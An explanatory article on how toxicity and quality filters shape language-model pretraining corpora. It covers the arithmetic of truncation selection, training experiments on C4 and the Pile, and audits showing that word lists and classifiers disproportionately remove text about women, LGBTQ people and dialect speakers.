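# Removing the worst pretraining documents: how quality and toxicity filters change language models

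## What pretraining filters remove and how their effects are measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), gradually adjusting it to predict each next token better. This first and longest stage produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, such as fine-tuning on sample conversations.

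Most pretraining text comes from the web and includes spam, navigation menus, copied pages and abuse, so developers discard much of it before training. Some want a more capable model for the same amount of computation, others want a model that is less likely to insult its users, and many want both. Pretraining filters are rules or classifiers (programs that label or score text) that select which documents to drop. A toxicity filter drops text that scores as insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful. A quality filter drops text that scores as poor, which often means only that it is unlike some reference text such as Wikipedia. It isn't obvious that either kind improves a model, because a model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse, and pages that a classifier scores as poor may still contain something worth learning.

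### From web crawl to training corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *FLUX* (2026), the pipelines that turn it into a corpus largely share the same core design, and the important differences are in how developers configure the filters. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company JD.com on a model it pretrained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a recent pipeline step by step.

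Software first extracts the running text from each page by stripping out the HTML code, menus and boilerplate. A block list then removes known malicious addresses, and a small classifier keeps only documents that it identifies with high confidence as English or Chinese. In *CCNet* (2019), an older pipeline, for example, the classifier gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for each of 176 languages, and the pipeline discards the page if its highest score does not exceed a threshold, or cutoff score, of 0.5.

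JD.com then applies heuristic rules, which are quick tests of surface features such as sentence length, the presence of punctuation and common function words, or the amount of repetition. It also runs a classifier for content that its policies prohibit. After that it removes near-duplicates. The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of seven units and calculates the similarity of two documents as |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are their sets of runs. This is the share of all their runs that they have in common. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the software estimates the similarity from short numerical signatures. Documents with a similarity of 0.9 or above count as duplicates, and only one from each group stays. In the last step, fine-tuned language models delete leftover advertisements line by line and rate each document on qualities such as factual accuracy,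 coherence and density of information. JD.com keeps only documents with a high overall rating.

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual sequence as quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering, though not everyone follows this order.

JD.com gives no amounts for these steps, but the American developer Reflection does in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. It then sorted the documents by subject and filtered each subject separately. The table shows how many trillion tokens remained after each stage, excluding text in languages other than English.

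| Subject | Before | After near-duplicate removal | After heuristic rules | After classifier scores | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 19% |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Total | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

Duplicates alone account for half of the text. The cruder steps remove more than four fifths of it before the quality classifiers run, so an experiment that compares "filtered" with "unfiltered" data may well start from a pool that has already been heavily filtered.

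The cruder steps can also do damage of their own. Many developers copy a set of heuristic rules from MassiveWeb, a web corpus that DeepMind built for an earlier model. When Reflection applied those rules to its finished technical collections, they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each. It wrote separate rules for each subject instead. To choose them, it had a language model grade a sample of documents from 0 to 4 and computed an efficiency for each candidate rule:

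e = (mean grade of the kept text − mean grade of the whole pool) / share of tokens removed

A hypothetical rule that removes a tenth of the tokens and raises the mean grade from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of 0.

### Word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers

The simplest content filter is a word list. Google's researchers used one to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), the original C4 left out every document that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Such a filter removes a news report that quotes a single listed obscenity as well as an obscene page.

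A toxicity classifier gives a graded score instead. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a number from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). It was trained on online forum comments that annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. According to Longpre and colleagues, the documentation recommends a threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals.

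The score itself gives no basis for narrowing that wide range. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score does not measure how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how many annotators agreed. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any web crawl. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion, which suits comment sections better than novels or court records. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so a developer who submitted a long web page without splitting it got a score for only its opening lines.

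Perspective API's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its influence will last longer, because others train classifiers on labelled comments that Jigsaw also released. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that the toxicity filter of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, is one such classifier.

Developers usually train a quality classifier to distinguish reference documents, which they regard as good, from ordinary web pages. The classifier's score for a new document is the estimated probability that it belongs with the references, so the choice of references determines what "quality" means. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. For LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining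 via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the references for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, were synthetic instructions for assistants and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. That classifier favours documents that read like helpful answers and gives encyclopaedia articles no special advantage.

Longpre and colleagues stress that they use "toxic" and "low-quality" for documents that trigger a classifier, whatever a human reader would think of them. Classifier scores and human judgments can differ widely. Reflection hand-picked a small set of plainly good and plainly bad pages and measured how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a score of 0.65 for the DCLM-Baseline classifier and 0.52 for the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational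 web pages. Reflection chose the pages to be difficult and labeled them by its own idea of quality, so these scores do not prove that either classifier is useless for training. They do suggest that developers select rather different text when they filter for "quality".

### Discarding the worst or keeping only the best

A filter can define what to discard and treat everything else as usable, as a word list does, or it can define what to keep. When the filter uses a single score, these approaches differ only in the threshold. If each document d has a score s(d), where higher is better, the developer keeps the documents for which s(d) ≥ t. Setting t at the 5th percentile removes the worst 5% of the pool, while setting it at the 90th keeps only the best 10%.

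In practice the score usually changes as well. A toxicity classifier is trained to distinguish abusive comments from ordinary ones, so its ranking is informative at the abusive end, but a page that scores 0.02 is hardly better to learn from than one that scores 0.04. A quality classifier based on reference text should be most informative at the good end. If keeping the best tenth of documents by quality helps a model more than removing the worst twentieth by toxicity, the cause may be the depth of the cut or the difference between the scores. Researchers can separate the two by moving the threshold on one score. They can also run an inverse filter, which discards the documents at the good end, to test whether the score tracks anything that affects the model.

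Recent developers have removed very different parts of their pretraining data. Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from Swiss universities, is an example of removing the worst documents. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. The training examples were annotated for bias by origin, gender and sexuality, religion or ability, and for violence and abuse; a text that scored above zero in any category counted as toxic. For Chinese, they added a collection of sexist comments. They used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, then scored the web documents and dropped the 5% with the highest scores in each language.

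This percentile cut needs only a ranking, so nobody has to decide what a score of 0.7 means. But it removes 5% from every language, whether that language's web pages are mostly harmless or mostly vile. The developers did not apply it to code, mathematics, or two educational collections that they considered sufficiently filtered already. One of those collections, FineWeb-Edu, was made by keeping only the best documents from the web corpus FineWeb. Apertus uses versions that hold about 10% and about 33% of FineWeb, so its training data combines removing the worst documents with keeping only the best.

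DCLM-Baseline is near the other extreme, keeping roughly 1 to 2% of the original crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024) scores each document by the classifier's probability and keeps the top 10%. Earlier steps have already removed most of the crawl by then, leaving a pool of 24 trillion tokens by the count in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

Reflection's model falls in between. Reflection sorted the general English text that passed its heuristic rules into twenty equal-sized tiers by quality score and kept the top nine, or 45%. It also filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't give a threshold for that filter.

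### Testing the models that result

Researchers measure a filter's effects by pretraining models that differ only in how their data was filtered and giving them the same tests. For toxicity filters, the most direct test measures how toxic the model's output is. Researchers have the model continue the beginnings of texts, score the continuations with a classifier, and report, for example, the share that scores above a threshold. Many use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web page excerpts with toxicity labels from Perspective API.

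Researchers often use Perspective API to score models' output for toxicity as well as to filter training data. Among 223 papers that used it, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. If a developer does both, the evaluation hides the classifier's mistakes. For example, if the classifier wrongly scores a harmless dialect as toxic, the filter removes the dialect from the training data, and the model then gets a better toxicity score for not writing it. The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A drop in toxic generation is therefore much easier to believe when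 the same classifier version scored the models being compared.

Toxicity detection is a different skill, in which the model classifies a text as toxic or not. Longpre and colleagues measure it on three collections. Social Bias Frames consists largely of social media posts with judgements of offensiveness. DynaHate contains hate speech and harmless text that people wrote to fool a classifier. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of which are hostile without using rude words. The researchers fine-tune each model on a collection's training examples before testing it, so if a filtered model still does worse than an unfiltered one, fine-tuning did not make up for the data the filter removed.

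To test general ability more broadly, Longpre and colleagues use 30 question-answering datasets from a range of subjects, also after fine-tuning. They report each result relative to a baseline, usually a model trained on the unfiltered data. Such tests are close to what users want from a model, but they can favour one filter over another. For example, a filter whose classifier uses answers to questions as its reference text may well help most on question-answering tests.

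Validation loss avoids tasks altogether. It is the model's average prediction error on text that its developers held out from training:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3 means the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 5%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses loss to compare models trained on filtered data with models trained on the whole pool. Reflection converts loss into compute efficiency, which is the compute its standard recipe would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new recipe used. It treats changes of less than 5% as noise.

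Loss is sensitive to small differences that a benchmark would miss, but it depends on the choice of held-out text. Text that has passed through the same filter as the training data favours the filtered model because it resembles what that model was trained on, and text from the raw web favours the unfiltered model for the same reason.

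## How far cutting off the worst documents can move an average

The simplest argument for removing the worst documents is arithmetic, since dropping the lowest scores from a list raises its average. The size of the increase depends on how much text the filter removes and how much worse that text was than the rest.

### The mean-shift identity

Suppose a filter removes a share p of a pool. Write m for the mean score of the whole pool, m_R for the mean of the removed documents and m_K for the mean of the kept ones. The pool's mean is the weighted average of the two parts:

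m = p · m_R + (1 − p) · m_K

Subtracting this from m_K gives the gain:

m_K − m = p · (m_K − m_R)

Removing documents raises the average score by the share removed times the gap between the average scores of the kept and removed documents. This holds for any score and any way of choosing which documents to remove. Reflection's efficiency measure for heuristic rules is this gap.

Removing a fraction p of the documents moves the mean score by p times the gap between the mean scores of the kept and removed documents. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gap can't exceed 1, so removing 5% of the documents can't move the mean by more than 0.05, however good the classifier is.

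To say more we need the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), let z be the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and let the filter keep everything above it. With φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point:

share removed: p = Φ(z)

gain in the mean: λ = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

remaining spread: √(1 + zλ − λ²)

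The gain and the spread are in standard deviations of the original pool. Removing the worst 5% puts the cutoff z at −1.645, where the normal density φ is 0.103, so the gain is 0.103 / 0.95, or about 0.11. Keeping the best 10% puts z at 1.28, where φ is 0.1755, so the gain is 0.1755 / 0.10, or about 1.75.

| Cut | Gap between kept and removed | Gain in the mean | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|---|
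| Remove the worst 1% | 2.69 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Remove the worst 5% | 2.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Remove the worst 10% | 1.95 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Keep the best 45% | 1.60 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Keep the best 10% | 1.95 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| Keep the best 2% | 2.47 | 2.42 | 0.33 |

Apertus, Reflection and DCLM-Baseline made the 5%, 45% and 10% cuts, respectively, though their scores need not follow a bell curve. Removing the worst 10% and keeping only the best 10% have the same gap, but keeping the best moves the mean nine times as far because it removes nine times as much text. It also leaves only a tenth of the pool to train on, and the scores of those documents vary much less.

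Animal and plant breeders worked this out long ago and call it truncation selection. For a normally distributed trait, the share of the population kept fully determines the gain in standard deviations, according to the genetics textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* (2013). In *Efficiency of truncation selection*, Crow and Kimura (1979) describe a sharp cutoff as the most efficient form of selection in one direction, but they found only a modest loss when the advantage of a higher score rises gradually over one or two standard deviations. By analogy, a developer could sample documents with a probability that rises with the score, keep a few of the poor ones, and lose little of the gain.

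### Skewed traits

Most web pages contain little abuse and a few contain a lot, so toxicity probably doesn't follow a bell curve. Take a hypothetical pool in which 95% of documents have a toxicity score of 0.05 and 5% have a score of 0.8. The mean is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0875. Removing the most toxic 5% lowers the mean to 0.05, a 43% reduction.

Removing the worst 5% of this pool shifts its mean by 0.23 standard deviations, about twice the shift from the same cut on a bell curve and the most any distribution allows. If a filter removes a fraction p of the documents, the gap between the mean scores of the removed and kept documents contributes p(1 − p) × gap² to the pool's variance. This contribution can't exceed the whole variance, so the shift, which equals p × gap, can't exceed √(p / (1 − p)) standard deviations. Keeping only the best 10% of this pool would discard another 85% of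 the text without lowering the mean below 0.05.

In the reverse example, the trait is usefulness, and 95% of documents score 0.05 while 5% score 0.8. Removing the worst 5% barely raises the mean, from 0.0875 to 0.089, while keeping only the best 10% raises it to 0.425. The better approach depends on which end of the distribution has the long tail.

Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 at five toxicity thresholds, which kept 98% of the data at a threshold of 0.95, 95% at 0.9, 86% at 0.7, 76% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.3. If the documents in each band lie on average at its midpoint, the mean score for the whole corpus is roughly 0.34. Dropping the worst 5% lowers it to about 0.31, and dropping the worst 39% lowers it to about 0.16. The midpoints are a guess, but wherever the documents lie within their bands, the 5% cut lowers the mean by only 0.025 to 0.04. That is a reduction of roughly a tenth, compared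 with 43% in the hypothetical pool. Since the score doesn't measure severity, the cut may remove a larger share of the actual abuse than this estimate implies.

### Imperfect scores and side effects

A filter acts on a score, and the developer wants to change the trait that the score is supposed to measure. Let r be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal, a document whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has an expected trait value r standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over the kept documents:

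gain in the trait = r × gain in the score

With r = 0.5, removing the worst 5% improves the trait by 0.05 standard deviations, and keeping only the best 10% improves it by 0.88. Breeders call r the accuracy of selection. Groen Kennisnet's *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, a Dutch teaching page on animal breeding, lists r, the variation in the trait and the share selected as the three main factors in genetic gain. Reflection's tests of quality classifiers suggest that r may be low for text. A single r is also a crude summary of a classifier that is informative at only one end of its scale.

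The same formula applies to traits the developer didn't mean to change. If the score has a correlation of −0.2 with the variety of dialects in a document, keeping the best 10% of documents lowers the average variety by 0.35 standard deviations, and removing the worst 5% lowers it by 0.02. Under joint normality, the ratio of side effect to intended effect is the same at every threshold, so a developer who wants a better ratio needs a different score.

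The mean-shift identity still applies to the second trait without joint normality, so that trait's average falls if the removed documents were above average on it and rises if they were below. Filtering on either toxicity or quality may well worsen the other in this way, since Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had better quality scores than those with low ones.

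### Why a model's output need not follow the corpus

All of this concerns the corpus, but developers want to change the model. Even in breeding, the offspring's average shifts less than that of the selected parents. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes a long-running corn experiment in which the mean oil content of the kernels was 4.78% in 1897. The 24 individuals chosen for breeding averaged 5.2% and their offspring averaged 5.1%, so about three quarters of the gain carried over.

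With a language model there is no such fixed fraction, because a model learns what tends to follow a given context. Suppose that a corpus contains several kinds of document and that a model has learned it perfectly. For each kind k, the weight it has in the model's continuation of a prompt is

P(k | prompt) ∝ P(k) × P(prompt | k)

A filter that randomly removes some documents of one kind changes only P(k), the share of that kind in the corpus. The other factor, how often those documents contain such a prompt, can easily outweigh P(k).

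Suppose 5% of documents are abusive and a particular opening is 100 times as common in abusive documents as in ordinary ones. The odds that its continuation is abusive are (5 / 95) × 100, or about 5.3 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If a filter removes half of the abusive documents, the probability falls to 72%, a reduction of only about a seventh. For an opening that is 100 times as common in ordinary documents, the probability was 0.05% before filtering, so no filter could make a visible difference.

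A model's output should follow its training corpus most closely when there is no prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested this by giving five models only a start-of-sentence marker. Each model could be expected to produce at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts. GPT-1 reached high scores in fewer attempts than the others, perhaps because its training text was more toxic.

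The prompt has a very large influence on toxic generation. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. The model trained on all of it scored 88.9 for toxic generation on toxic prompts and 45.4 on non-toxic ones. They then retrained it nine times, leaving out one group of sources each time, and neither score changed by more than 4 points, even when 27% of the data was removed. Removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the corpus, changed the score on non-toxic prompts most, raising it to 49.4. This may be noise, since each version was trained only once, but removing so little text would hardly change an average over the corpus.

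*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) reports a similar gap, about 76% versus 30%, for a model that looks up related passages as it generates text. Part of that gap probably comes from the lookup, because toxic prompts tend to retrieve toxic passages.

A cleaner demonstration keeps the corpus and the model fixed and changes only the prompt. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They then sampled 4,096 texts from the finished model with no prompt and again with Wikipedia's address as the prompt. The address substantially lowered the texts' average toxicity. It also lowered toxicity, though by less, in a model trained without addresses in front of its documents. The choice of address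 also affected accuracy on a test of common-sense questions, which was 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

Even a model trained on almost no abusive text will continue an abusive prompt. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4, which they treated as clean, with varying amounts of 4chan text added. On ToxiGen prompts, output toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 49.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text and 41.4 for the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the figures were 46.1 and 31.2. By the mean-shift identity, removing a tenth of a corpus lowers its mean by at most 10 points on such a scale. The 15-point drop on RealToxicityPrompts is therefore probably larger than the change in the corpus, and the 8-point drop on ToxiGen may be smaller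 or larger. This makes the corpus average a poor guide to the size of the effect, which it may understate or overstate.

### Text that teaches something else

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* distinguishes unwanted text that changes which contexts occur in a corpus from unwanted text that changes what follows a given context. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto argue that new contexts do language models little harm and that the damage comes from contradictory continuations. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" should teach a model the wrong capital, whereas a page of spam mostly teaches it how spam continues.

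To estimate how much of the web is harmful in this sense, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents that matched rare keywords from test questions in four subjects. A language model then judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported it and 0.23 contradicted it, and the other three subjects were more lopsided. Most of the matches did neither. This check was very small and covered only questions with distinctive keywords, and it can't rule out that falsehoods are common on other subjects.

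Their other test shows the role of context directly. They took a sample of Common Crawl and added twice as much text from other pages, with each page's words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model trained on both predicted ordinary web text better than one trained on the sample alone. The advantage disappeared on the first token of each document, where no earlier words indicate whether the page is scrambled.

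Scrambled pages can help because they still contain information, such as that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. A filter that removes these pages also removes that information, although whether a model can use it without confusing scrambled and ordinary text depends on the model's capacity. Abusive text also contains useful information, namely examples of abuse, and Li and colleagues found that toxicity detection improved steadily as they added more of it. The mean-shift identity doesn't account for this information because it represents each removed document only by its score.

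### Predictions for the training experiments

If the average score of the corpus determines the model's behaviour, toxic generation should fall only slightly when a filter removes the worst 5% of C4 and much more when it removes 39%. The inverse filters are a sharper test of this. Longpre and colleagues also removed the 8% of C4 with toxicity scores below 0.06, which raises the mean score by about 0.03 by the same midpoint estimate. Removing the worst 5% lowers the mean by only slightly more, so the two filters should have effects of similar size in opposite directions.

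One model was trained on C4 without the worst 27% by quality score, and another without the best 27%. Both had the same amount of data, so any difference between them must come from which documents were removed or from noise between training runs. If the score tracks something that models need, removing the best documents should do clear harm.

The account based on context instead predicts that filtering will change the output much more on prompts that resemble the removed documents than on ordinary ones. Experiments that report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately can test this. If models also learn to recognise abuse from the documents that filtering removes, filtering should make them worse at detecting toxicity as they generate less of it, and a model trained with the inverse toxicity filter should detect it best.

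## What the filters discard, according to audits of corpora

To find out what a filter discards, researchers can run it over a corpus and then count, sort or read the text on either side of the threshold. These audits don't require training a model, so they cost far less than experiments that do. They have led to complaints that filters both discard harmless text by or about certain groups of people and keep a lot of harmful text.

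### Toxicity and quality in C4 and the Pile

Before training any models, Longpre and colleagues scored the documents in C4 and the Pile for toxicity and quality, and measured features such as length and profanity. They scored toxicity with Perspective API and quality with the classifier Google used for its GLaM and PaLM models, a simple program that estimates from a document's words whether it resembles Wikipedia and books. They used a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list.

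In both C4 and the Pile, the most toxic documents had higher quality scores than the less toxic ones. They were also 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile. Books probably explain part of this. They had the most toxic and sexual content of any group of sources in the Pile, and only Wikipedia scored higher on quality. Novels are well edited, but they may describe sex or contain swearing.

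Academic papers, biomedical articles and code scored low on quality, presumably because their vocabulary differs from that of an encyclopaedia or a novel. Filtering out the lowest-scoring documents would therefore remove a lot of specialist text that few people would call bad.

When Longpre and colleagues sorted documents by quality instead of toxicity, the high and low groups hardly differed in toxicity. This can be true even if toxic documents are more likely to pass a quality filter, because very toxic documents are a small part of either group. Suppose that 5% of documents are toxic, and that 60% of the toxic ones and 50% of the others pass the filter. Toxic documents then make up 5.9% of the text that passes and 4.0% of the text that fails. The filter has made the corpus slightly more toxic, although the average toxicity of the two groups barely differs.

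### What C4's word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list, which was originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones kept.

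A longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words occur independently, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of removal, a story of 5,000 words has a 39% chance, and a novel is almost certain to be removed. When Longpre and colleagues applied the same list to the Pile, it removed 29% of the corpus, perhaps because the Pile includes whole books.

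Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the removed documents and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity words and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association, well ahead of words for race or ethnicity. Pornographic sites use words such as "lesbian" as labels, so this association alone doesn't show that the list made mistakes. The researchers therefore read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these concerned same-sex marriage or dating.

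The best-known result is that the list removed 42% of the documents classified as African American English and 32% of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers could not identify the writers, so they used a statistical model to assign each document to one of four varieties of English. The model had learned from 60 million tweets how word use varies with the ethnic make-up of an area.

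These gaps are large, but the word list is not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise its share only to about 0.11%. The model used to identify dialect was trained on tweets and may misjudge web pages. The comparison also doesn't measure how many of the removed documents were abusive or pornographic. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists at all.

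Quality filters may favour the writing of wealthier students, even without any information about income. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a test in which a rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter was applied to articles from American high school newspapers. Using only school newspapers held the type of publication fixed, and each school's ZIP code linked its articles to local conditions. The hypothesis was that schools in wealthier areas would publish articles closer to the formal, professional prose that such a filter favours.

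### Seven filters on the same web pages

Word lists are now only one of several kinds of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most recent developers release neither their filtering code nor the results. Outside auditors therefore usually test a reconstructed filter or a public tool instead of the filter that produced a particular corpus.

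The two researchers compared seven such filters on five samples of about 103,000 pages each, all from the August 2024 crawl. Software found people's names on the pages and looked up their gender and origin in a database derived mostly from Wikidata, the data collection behind Wikipedia. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows women's share of the remaining mentions. Before filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of mentions.

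| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
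| Quality, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Quality, WebText copy as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The effect is mostly in that direction, although Hatebase removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women, and the differences for Perspective API are negligible. But none of the five word lists and classifiers lowered women's share of mentions by more than about 0.3 percentage points, while one of the quality filters raised it by more than 3 points.

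Subject matter probably accounts for some of the gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common in the samples as a whole. Other removals look like errors. For example, the phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list.

The toxicity filters also differed in what they flagged. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged nearly all of the sentences that Perspective API flagged, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. Two developers who both report that they "removed toxic content" may therefore have removed largely different text.

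The results for the quality filters provide further evidence on the relation that Longpre and colleagues found. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The WebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is no substitute for safety. Their figures support a stronger conclusion, because the WebText-based filter raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text by about a quarter.

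These samples cover only people with an entry in the database, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than others. The filters were also mostly applied to single sentences, whereas developers usually discard whole documents, and this difference affects how much is removed. Perspective API removed about 0.1% of mentions here at a threshold of 0.8, but 5% of C4 at a threshold of 0.9 when Longpre and colleagues filtered documents.

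### Human judgments of flagged sentences

A high removal rate is a problem only if the removed text was worth keeping, and finding that out requires reading it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four filters on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl pages: C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a deployed system's inputs and outputs for unsafe content.

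Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The reasons they gave most often were practical information, political viewpoints and the representation of a group. One sentence that Dolma's classifier had flagged explained how to scrape a wart to examine it.

The 88.5% figure suggests that many flags fall on text that a careful reader would leave in, but it is not an error rate for filters in general. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the doubtful cases. The panel was also narrow, with only two students, who disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

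Stranisci and colleagues also report that C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men (61.4% against 47.3%). They describe a general pattern across filters and guardrails, but among the four filters, the word list accounts for most of it. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

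The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary text. This method can show a gap between groups even when a filter flags both at the same rate. For example, a word list might flag 10 out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If a second filter flags 30 other sentences about the first group and 5 about the second, the list's rate among flagged sentences is 10 out of 40 for the first group and 10 out of 15 for the second. The published figures also don't quite fit the described method. The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%, but the total should be at least 100% if every sentence had a flag.

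The word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central America, the most extreme figure, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The high rate may come from many near-identical sentences, such as repeated advertisements, so it may not reflect how filters generally treat mentions of the region.

### Harmful text that remains

The same audit used guardrail models to look for harm in 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5 to 4.2%) as unsafe. Many of these classifications were for problems that toxicity filters do not target, such as intellectual property and privacy, which accounted for about two thirds of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard flagged. But MD-Judge, another guardrail, placed 2,948 sentences in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which is much closer to what the filters are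 meant to detect.

Not all of these are harmful text that the filters missed. In the sample of 500, the two students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a guardrail had flagged, so a guardrail's flag is no better evidence of harm than a filter's. Some are clear misses, such as an advertisement for webcam sex performers that all four filters passed.

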